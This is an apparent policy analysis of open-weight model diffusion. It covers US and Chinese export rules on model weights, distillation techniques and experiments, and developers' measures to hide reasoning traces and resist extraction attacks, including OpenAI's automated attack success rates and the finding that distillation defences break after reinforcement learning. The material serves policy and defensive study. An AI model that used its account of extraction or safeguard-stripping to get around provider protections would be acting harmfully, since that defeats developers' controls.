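A government can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall them once they are online, because anyone can copy them. The American and Chinese governments have both written export rules for weights with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the rules treat publication differently. The American rule, which the government never enforced, exempted publication. The Chinese draft of October 2026 would require a licence to publish weights, though officials promise to grant it almost automatically.

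### Washington's exemption for published weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency within the department, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect and evaluate evidence about their risks and be ready to act. It based its assessment on marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing weights adds to what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools. The agency thought the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

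In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for firms from close allies.

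The entry exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one.

Under the rule, an American developer that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed a licence to run a copy on servers in India. If it had posted the weights online, people in India could have downloaded them without one. The rule therefore placed a small burden on keeping a model closed and none on publishing it. Publishing the model would also have exempted every weaker closed model, so the rule would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. It might have slowed private transfers of closed weights, but it could not have slowed open release.

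For the same reason, no open-weight release depended on when the rule ended, so its end is weak evidence about diffusion. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. ChinaTalk (2026) dates the rescission to that month, but the formal repeal came only in November 2026.

### What a government can still control

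A later American order affected paying customers instead. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department soon withdrew the order, according to a trade bulletin that the Shenzhen city government published on July 6.

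The order worked within days because Anthropic controlled access to the models. No one could have switched off Kimi K3 in the same way after Moonshot posted its weights on July 27. Khawam argues in the legal publication Lawfare that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Once a model's weights are online, a government can restrict its use only by controlling something people need to run it. Kimi K3 is so large that many users lack the hardware to run it and will depend on a hosting company. A government could forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host the model, but hosts elsewhere would continue, so this would reduce access in that country without ending it. It would not work for a model small enough to run on a laptop, because users would not need a host. Governments have more options before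 the next model exists, because its developer still needs chips and perhaps another model's outputs. Controls on those can delay the next model but cannot reverse the spread of the current one.

### The House report

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on November 20, 2026. The committees began investigating in April and took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. Much of that use is hard to trace, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

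The committees' recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction of capabilities, and setting durable rules with allies. Most of these would affect American users or Chinese developers' access to American models, while the published weights would stay online. An American alternative would let more people run a strong model. If the government discouraged the use of Chinese models without providing a substitute, fewer people in the United States could do so, and there would be little effect elsewhere.

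The committees also wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main evidence is Anthropic's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the committees are right on that test. But Epoch AI's broader index of cyber skills put the same model six to seven months behind. Whether the report is right about a shrinking lag therefore depends on which evaluation a reader trusts, though even a six-month lag would probably concern the committees.

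The committees also see a danger in the terms Chinese companies set for their models. Some new licences require big companies to negotiate their own deals with the developer, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' use of its strongest models. They therefore fear both that Chinese weights will keep spreading and that American companies will come to depend on them and then lose access.

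### China's draft catalogue

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Beijing has used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

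Twenty-three of the proposed entries concern AI. Six are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft for Chinese companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The entry that matters most for diffusion restricts the "core technology" of large models, including weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training and use. The American rule covered only weights, while the Chinese draft also covers know-how that even open-weight developers usually keep to themselves.

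This entry covers any model that meets at least one of the draft's three tests: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten.

A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times said the tests apply to models trained on "important data", China's legal term for information whose leak could harm national security or public welfare. That would make the entry much narrower. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), both treat training on important data as a separate ground for control.

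The draft leaves open several ways to take a covered model abroad. The Commerce Ministry explained most of them in answers to reporters, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted in full.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Relies on weights, code or papers that are already public | Exempt |
| Publishes new weights | Needs a licence, granted automatically |
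| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Hands the weights to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No licence |

The Chinese draft's automatic licence would normally have the same effect as the American rule's exemption, since the ministry says companies that report an open release can basically proceed at once. But the licence would let the government require a real review later, so the draft could slow open release without any new law. The American rule could not have done this because its exemption put open release outside the government's control.

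The automatic licence also has a gap that may matter more than the headline tests. Akin notes that it applies to restricted technologies, so it would not cover banned ones. One of the proposed bans covers AI that generates malicious code and alters it to evade detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If officials decided that a general-purpose model met those criteria, its developer could not use the automatic licence to publish it, and the exemption for public technology would apply only if the weights were already public. Nobody yet knows whether Beijing would apply the ban to general-purpose models, but the possibility gives developers a reason to make their open models worse at hacking.

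### Two models under the tests

Kimi K3 clearly meets the parameter test. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is one of only four Chinese models over two trillion since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's count, reported by ChinaTalk. It does not meet the compute test of 10^26 FLOP, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached as of October 20. ChinaTalk explains that designs like K3's, which activate only a few experts for each token, need little training compute for their size, so the parameter test covers models that the compute test would miss.

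Meeting a test in the draft makes little difference to K3's users, because the draft exempts public material and Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and some of its training infrastructure in July. Moonshot would need a licence to sell a foreign company its unpublished checkpoints or training code once the draft took effect.

LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in June, is harder to classify. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, which puts it below the size threshold, and it is below the compute threshold too. But a test version had already reached the top three worldwide by number of calls on OpenRouter, according to 中华网's *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型，总参数规模1.6万亿，全程由国产算力训练* (2026). The draft's top-ten test considers worldwide call volume, alongside overall performance, specialised skills, safety and training efficiency. If officials accepted OpenRouter's figures,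 LongCat-2.0 would have needed a licence despite being below both thresholds. Community feedback put the test version close to Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Opus 4.8, so the call-volume measure can catch a popular model that is not at the frontier.

The ranking test is also unstable. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk notes that different rankings often disagree. Arena, where users vote between anonymous models' answers, put no Chinese model in its overall top ten for the week of November 23–29. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On Arena's list for building web pages, however, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth, and its seven-point lead over the tenth model was well within the margin of error. Versions of Anthropic's Claude took six of the ten overall places. A Chinese model could drop out of the top ten because an American company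 had released several variants of its own.

According to Akin's summary, the ranking applies "at the time of export", so a developer starting to train a model may not know whether it will need a licence. This uncertainty would fall mainly on the leading developers. Because the lag depends on the best open-weight model, a rule that affected only a few models could lengthen it without affecting hundreds of weaker releases.

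### Registration and the wait for a final text

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must now register exports of any listed technology in advance, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for foreign use, and deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the last item to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review later reversed the deal. Officials could now use export law as well as investment law against such a sale.

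The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may be aimed at open-sourcing, since people can download open weights without signing a contract. It found no earlier case of Beijing requiring registration while a catalogue revision was still a draft, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license.

Registration does not seem to have held anyone up for long. On October 22, six days after the requirement began, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had a reason to show the system running smoothly, and two companies are a small sample. DeepSeek registered even though none of its models had reached two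 trillion parameters, so it must have done so because of another test or another entry, or to be safe. This suggests that companies may report more than the draft strictly requires.

Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg) still called it a proposal on November 17, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on December 3. Law firms' articles can be weeks old when they appear, though. Akin's, dated November 20, describes comments as still due on November 15.

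Because the draft exempts models that are already public, ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule is final. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, at roughly three trillion parameters, would be one candidate. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba said in September it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, all of which would exceed the thresholds. A burst of large open releases this winter could therefore be a response to the coming restriction, and it would make diffusion look stronger than it will be afterwards.

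### Closing the models or selling access

Observers disagree about what Beijing wants. Some see the draft as a step towards closing China's best models. Chilukuri of CNAS sees a possible turn away from open weights, and the Commerce Ministry had already talked to leading developers in July about barring public release. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views its models' cyber capabilities as "strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls". The ministry stresses the danger of malicious actors using AI against critical systems in its explanation of the draft.

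The other view is that Beijing wants to protect its companies' intellectual property while they sell access to their models. ChinaTalk puts the large-model entry among the controls that seem mainly about intellectual property, and the exceptions support this. Foreign customers could still use every restricted model through an API, which earns money without revealing the weights. Licences would be required for sales of weights, transfers of know-how and foreign takeovers. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the spokesperson also promised to support open-source development and sharing.

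Neither view explains the whole draft. If officials cared only about intellectual property, it would be strange to approve the publication of weights so readily, since publication gives a company's work to every competitor. If Beijing meant to close its models now, it probably would not have offered automatic licences for open-sourcing. The draft makes more sense if officials want foreigners to keep adopting Chinese models and also want the power to make exceptions. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that intellectual property protection "weighs on national security", so Chinese officials may not see protecting the two as separate aims.

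The final text will help settle the disagreement. If it keeps the automatic licence for open releases and defines the malicious-code ban narrowly, Beijing is probably protecting know-how and takeover targets, and open-weight diffusion should continue much as before. If it drops the automatic licence for models above the thresholds, or makes it conditional on a safety review, the lag should grow. But the commercial effect could be the same under either view. Publishing weights would require a licence and selling access would not, so a company undecided about releasing its weights would have another reason to keep them private.

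### From a draft to a withheld model

A draft is weak evidence because governments often abandon or soften their proposals. The US government never enforced its own rule on weights, and the Chinese government may still change the ranking test or the exceptions. But a draft can alter behaviour before it becomes law. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release in November and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies still released their models, but with reduced cyber capabilities, which worry governments most.

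These changes complicate the forecast that an open-weight model would gain full control on about 20 of ExploitBench's tasks by July 2027. If Chinese developers deliberately make their models worse at hacking, that forecast may fail even though followers are catching up in everything else. The effect on attackers will depend on how developers weaken the models. The House committees note that someone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. Restoring a skill that the developer left out of training would take more work.

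A rule in force is better evidence, provided it changes what companies do. China requires registration, but DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within a week. The American order of June 2026 lasted less than four weeks but cut off every customer of two frontier models. Counting the rules in force would give these two equal weight, although only the order interrupted anyone's access. It is more useful to measure how long a rule delays people's access to a model that is ready.

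A refused licence would matter far more. If the Chinese draft had been in force in July 2026 and officials had refused Moonshot's request to publish Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 would have remained the best open-weight model, and the lag on Epoch AI's index would have stood at 7.9 months instead of falling to 4.4. That difference of three and a half months is about the smallest that Epoch's averages could detect, if it lasted. Refusals may never become public, though. A company that expects a refusal may not apply, and it may give safety or commercial reasons for withholding its weights.

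Outsiders can look for hidden refusals by comparing release delays. If officials are holding up large models, the time between the launch of the paid service and the release of the weights should grow for Chinese models above two trillion parameters and stay about the same for smaller ones. ChinaTalk warns that developers could also design their models to stay below the threshold, so a cluster of new models just under two trillion parameters would be a sign that the rule is affecting model size even without refusals.

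Withholding a model's weights directly affects people who want to run it, but it is the weakest evidence of the cause. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without its weights, a month after the draft appeared, and Ding and Anderson's article presents this alongside the government's signals. But Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, at least a year before the draft, so the decision on Qwen4-Max is as consistent with its earlier practice as with a response to Beijing. It would be a stronger signal if a company that has published its flagships until now, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, withheld one after the final catalogue takes effect. GLM-5.5 could provide an early test if Z.ai releases it after that date, because at about three trillion parameters it would need a licence before anyone abroad could download it.

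## What distillation transfers, and what hiding reasoning traces prevents

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop competitors from training on its outputs, so leading American developers also hide their models' reasoning traces, which they consider especially valuable training material. Hiding the traces slows competitors only if their models learn much less from the outputs that remain visible, and experiments have given mixed results on whether they do.

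### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The term distillation comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a student learns to match its teacher's probabilities. To choose the next token, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. If a teacher gives three candidate tokens scores of 6, 4 and 2, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 2. Ordinary training data shows only that the first token is correct. The teacher's probabilities also show that the second is a much better guess than the third, and the higher temperature gives such differences more weight in training.

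Training adjusts the student to minimise this loss:

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, q₁)

The cross-entropy H(a, b) = −Σ a_i log b_i is smallest when b equals a. The teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T are p and q, the student's probabilities at temperature 1 are q₁, and y is the correct answer. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the correct answer. The factor T² offsets the first term's weaker influence at high temperatures.

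An API customer cannot train a student this way because APIs don't reveal the necessary probabilities, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Companies that distil their own models can access these probabilities. They can even train the student on the teacher's internal activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers.

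### Learning from text and from grades

A customer can still collect the teacher's text and train a student to reproduce it, a form of what developers call supervised fine-tuning. If x is the question and w_1, w_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log q(w_t | x, w_1, …, w_(t−1))

This treats the token the teacher happened to write as the only correct one. Averaged over many answers, it equals Hinton's loss with T = 1 and α = 1, so a customer could in principle recover the same information by paying for more answers. In the example above, the third token would appear about once in 63 answers, whereas a developer with access to the probabilities would see its 1.6% probability immediately.

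Training on reasoning traces uses the same formula, but the text includes the steps that led to the answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace can be thousands of tokens long.

In reinforcement learning, a stronger teacher model can also judge which of the student's own attempts succeeded. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that checking whether a program still works in full after translation into another programming language requires a capable judge, but checking that 1 + 2 = 3 does not. Developers can also use a strong model to remove errors and duplicates from training data.

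| What the student learns from | What its developer needs | Can an API customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | A score for every possible next token | No |
| Answers | The visible text | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | The full intermediate text | Only if the provider shows it |
| Grades | The teacher's judgement of the student's attempts | Yes |

The table shows what is technically possible, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method also has harmless uses, which makes violations hard to detect.

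### What a student gains from full traces

DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning, so models distilled from it indicate how much a student can gain when the teacher's reasoning is visible. Epoch AI compared R1 with four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
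|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on the other two tests. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small students seem to keep a teacher's skill on easier problems but lose it on hard ones and on questions that require wide knowledge.

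The compute that distillation saves also depends on the test. Epoch found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer could therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is by advertising its mathematics scores.

A distilled model can surpass its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was also once ahead of the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus.

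### Full traces compared with answers alone

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests how much three small student models learn from a teacher's full traces, from its final answers alone, and from traces rewritten to be less useful to a student. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on the full traces. It scored 13.6% with the rewritten traces and 6.1% with the answers alone. On MATH, the scores were 44.2%, 13.7% and 10.4%, in the same order.

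The comparison is harsher than a real customer's situation, so it is weaker evidence for hiding traces than it looks. APIs usually return a summary of the reasoning along with the answer, and the answer often contains the work, as a proof or a computer program includes all its steps. The students also got no RL after the fine-tuning, and a competing laboratory would almost certainly add it.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

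Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adding reinforcement learning (RL) after distillation changes the result. They first compared student models trained by distillation, by RL, or by distillation followed by RL, all on the same mathematics questions. RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

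Their explanation concerns the range of problems a student can solve at all. They measured pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. RL raised the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, while distillation did more to raise the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts.

RL strengthens attempts that succeed, so it can do little with a problem that the student never solves. A student with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but a student with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 1% chance. Distillation can raise a student's success rate from 0.01% to 2%, and RL can then make success routine.

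The teacher's data therefore need not be very good. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defence that alters a teacher's outputs so that students learn less from them. Students trained on mildly altered outputs did worse at first but almost caught up with the others after RL. Even the weakest version of the defence cut the teacher's performance by 10%, which is more than a company selling access to the teacher would probably accept.

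They also found that students that learned from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well after RL as students given the full traces. If this holds for large models, hiding the traces gives little protection as long as the provider still shows a summary. But the students had at most three billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost a thousand times as many. The tasks were also all mathematical, and the teachers were not the companies' strongest models. The researchers consider it an open question whether large models would lose something by learning from summaries instead of full traces.

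### OpenAI's study

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a comparable experiment on skills that worry the company more. All the students began as the same pretrained model. One group learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other group also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI measured how much better the students became at cyberattacks.

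After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better. After further RL, they kept their lead only at the highest level of computing power OpenAI tested, and the other students did better at lower levels, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is the computing power the students use when they answer.

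OpenAI concluded that protecting its traces can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills, but the result supports a weaker version of that claim. RL removed the advantage of exact traces at most levels of computing power, much as it did in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues. The remaining advantage at the highest level may still matter, since a determined attacker would let a model work on a target for as long as it needed. The experiment also didn't include a student with no access to the teacher, so it measures what the traces add to the visible output, not what distillation as a whole contributes.

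The study also bears on the restricted skills that open-weight models have been slowest to acquire, perhaps because teacher models refuse to demonstrate them. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that such refusals stopped a competitor from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its model's cyber skills. But OpenAI warns that a student model may also develop offensive skills from harmless programming help. That would fit Z.ai's account of the unexpectedly fast rise in GLM-5.3's cyber abilities.

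### How developers came to hide their traces

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw traces since o1 in September 2024, but DeepSeek left R1's open for anyone to read and train on. Google also showed Gemini's traces at first, and some prominent early research on reasoning used them. Google later hid them, and Lambert thinks this was probably because it feared distillation. Google and Anthropic both moved to summaries in 2025, and by 2026 GPT, Claude and Gemini models all returned summaries instead of the full reasoning.

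Providers compromise by showing summaries of reasoning traces, which let customers follow roughly how a model reached its answer while keeping passwords and other secrets in the trace from leaking. Showing less would harm paying customers, because a provider can rarely tell from one request whether someone wants a proof for research or for training data. Javaheri and colleagues expect users to prefer a good model with weak defences to a well-defended one that is harder to use.

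Someone may still recover a hidden reasoning trace, so developers have begun protecting the hidden text itself. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that ties Claude's encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic first applied it to accounts created from August 31, 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. Some customers have to rewrite legitimate software as a result. Some of the newest Claude models also let only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, use it. OpenAI introduced a similar link between reasoning and conversation in GPT-6.2.

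### Tests of how well the hiding works

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic gave the first figures on whether its newer defences work. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data, which The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens they extracted. Anthropic put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. However, it can count only the extraction it detects, so the drop would be overstated if some distillers had found ways to escape notice.

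OpenAI instead tested its defences with its own automated attacks, which used six models and adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for obtaining reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

The highest success rate for any kind of attack fell 60-fold, from 54.0% to 0.9%. The headline comparison, 54.0% to 0.2%, is a 270-fold fall, but an attacker would choose whichever kind of attack worked best. If attempts were independent and all cost the same, an attacker would have needed about two attempts per success before the change and about 111 after it. Each failure also gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account responsible.

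These are large improvements on an important measure, but OpenAI chose the attackers and evaluated the results itself. Automated testing may miss attacks that a patient team of specialists would find. The test also covers only one company's models. According to OKdiario, OpenAI was also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

A follower needs only one teacher, and can pick the least protected model that is still ahead of its own. Moonshot, for example, reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models. A follower can also learn from open-weight models, whose reasoning can't be hidden because they run on the user's machine. A developer that trails Kimi K3 can learn from K3 without using an American service. Hiding reasoning traces therefore protects only the capabilities that open-weight models have not reached, and fewer of them stay protected each time an open-weight model catches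 up.

### Chinese documents on distillation

The broadest evidence on how Chinese organisations use distillation is a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

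Some of the projects worked without the traces. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, whose reasoning OpenAI had hidden. They translated these with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 bilingual examples, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Other teams used models that did not produce long traces. Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

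A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and then reuse it as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Much of the activity Reuters found produces small models for specific tasks. This is evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence of how much it has contributed to the country's strongest models.

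### How much of the lag distillation explains

The people Reuters interviewed disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said there is no good analysis of the question. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

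According to CNAS, measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Researchers have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results don't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and programming tests and trail on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause this, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on commercially valuable skills.

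Epoch AI has made the most concrete estimate. It guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broad near-frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Pilz and colleagues' cost model can convert that reduction in compute into months. The table assumes that a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated after excluding distilled models.

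| Compute saved by distillation | Compute gap that remains | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 15 months |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 5 months |

A fivefold saving would bring the wait close to the four to six months that Epoch measures. On these assumptions, a follower that lost distillation entirely would fall another four to ten months behind. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the sixfold rate is a rough estimate.

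Lambert doubts that distillation is "a crucial factor" in what Chinese developers achieve in post-training, or that its effect would be easy to see in the lag. His main reason is that RL at scale requires the student to generate its own attempts. This accounts for most of the cost of RL, and another model's outputs cannot replace it. A strong teacher's outputs are also harder to use than they seem, since adding them sometimes makes the student worse.

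He takes the quantities seriously, though. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, he estimated that they contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he helped develop, used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning. MiniMax and Moonshot accounted for nearly all the exchanges, while DeepSeek had about 150,000, which he considered too few to affect its next model. A single figure for "Chinese models" would therefore hide large differences between developers.

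CNAS draws the opposite conclusion from the effort involved, arguing that firms in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile. They probably are worthwhile, but that does not make distillation essential. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra writes that Chinese laboratories, like his own, prefer distillation to hiring human experts because it is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality. China has plenty of experts who could write the data if necessary. He also thinks that distilled data mostly helps start training, and that the real gains come from reinforcement learning.

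If he is right, losing access to American models would raise followers' costs and delay them while they built another source of data. The delay would shrink as that source grew. If Washington's view is right, the lag would grow and last longer, because followers could not produce data as good as the outputs of a stronger model. The experiments favour the first view for mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL can make up for weak training data. They offer less guidance on long programming tasks, where checking the work may require a strong model.

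### What hidden traces can indicate

It is easy to observe that a developer hides its reasoning traces, but this is weak evidence that diffusion is slowing. R1 caught up with o1 quickly even though o1's traces were hidden, and the lag has shown no clear trend as other American developers began hiding theirs.

Tested resistance to extraction is more informative than whether a developer hides reasoning, because resistance can change while the policy stays the same. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both hide their reasoning, yet in OpenAI's tests, attackers recovered it 54.0% of the time from one and almost never from the other. These tests would be more useful if an independent institute ran the same attacks on every leading developer's models, since followers can extract reasoning from the least protected one. The institute would also need to test student models after reinforcement learning,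 because a defence that looks effective before that stage may not be effective after it.

Any effect on the lag will take time to appear, because followers keep the traces they have already collected. Those traces come from older teachers, though, and are less useful for matching newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented on November 17, 2026, is therefore a better test of the protections. If an open-weight model matched it by the middle of March 2027, in line with the recent four-month average, that would show followers can match a model without its traces.

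A longer wait would be harder to interpret, because the US rule on rented computing power took effect two days after the launch. The two causes should have somewhat different effects. A chip shortage should hold back a model's abilities generally. Better-protected traces should hurt most on problems whose answers reveal little of the work behind them, such as difficult mathematics with a single number as the answer, and least on programming, where the finished code is visible anyway.

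## Anti-distillation terms, account bans and sanctions

Hiding reasoning traces reduces what a competitor can learn from each answer. Leading American developers also forbid competitors to train on the answers, and close accounts they suspect of doing so. Since spring 2026, the US government has supported these developers with public accusations and threats of sanctions.

### What the terms forbid

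OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from training competing models. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid people to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its business agreement has a similar rule with a "Permitted Exception". Google bars customers from using its Gemini services to develop models that compete with those services. Anthropic goes further and bars customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's usage policy of November 12, 2026 also requires permission to train other AI models on Claude's outputs, apparently even if those models do not compete with Claude.

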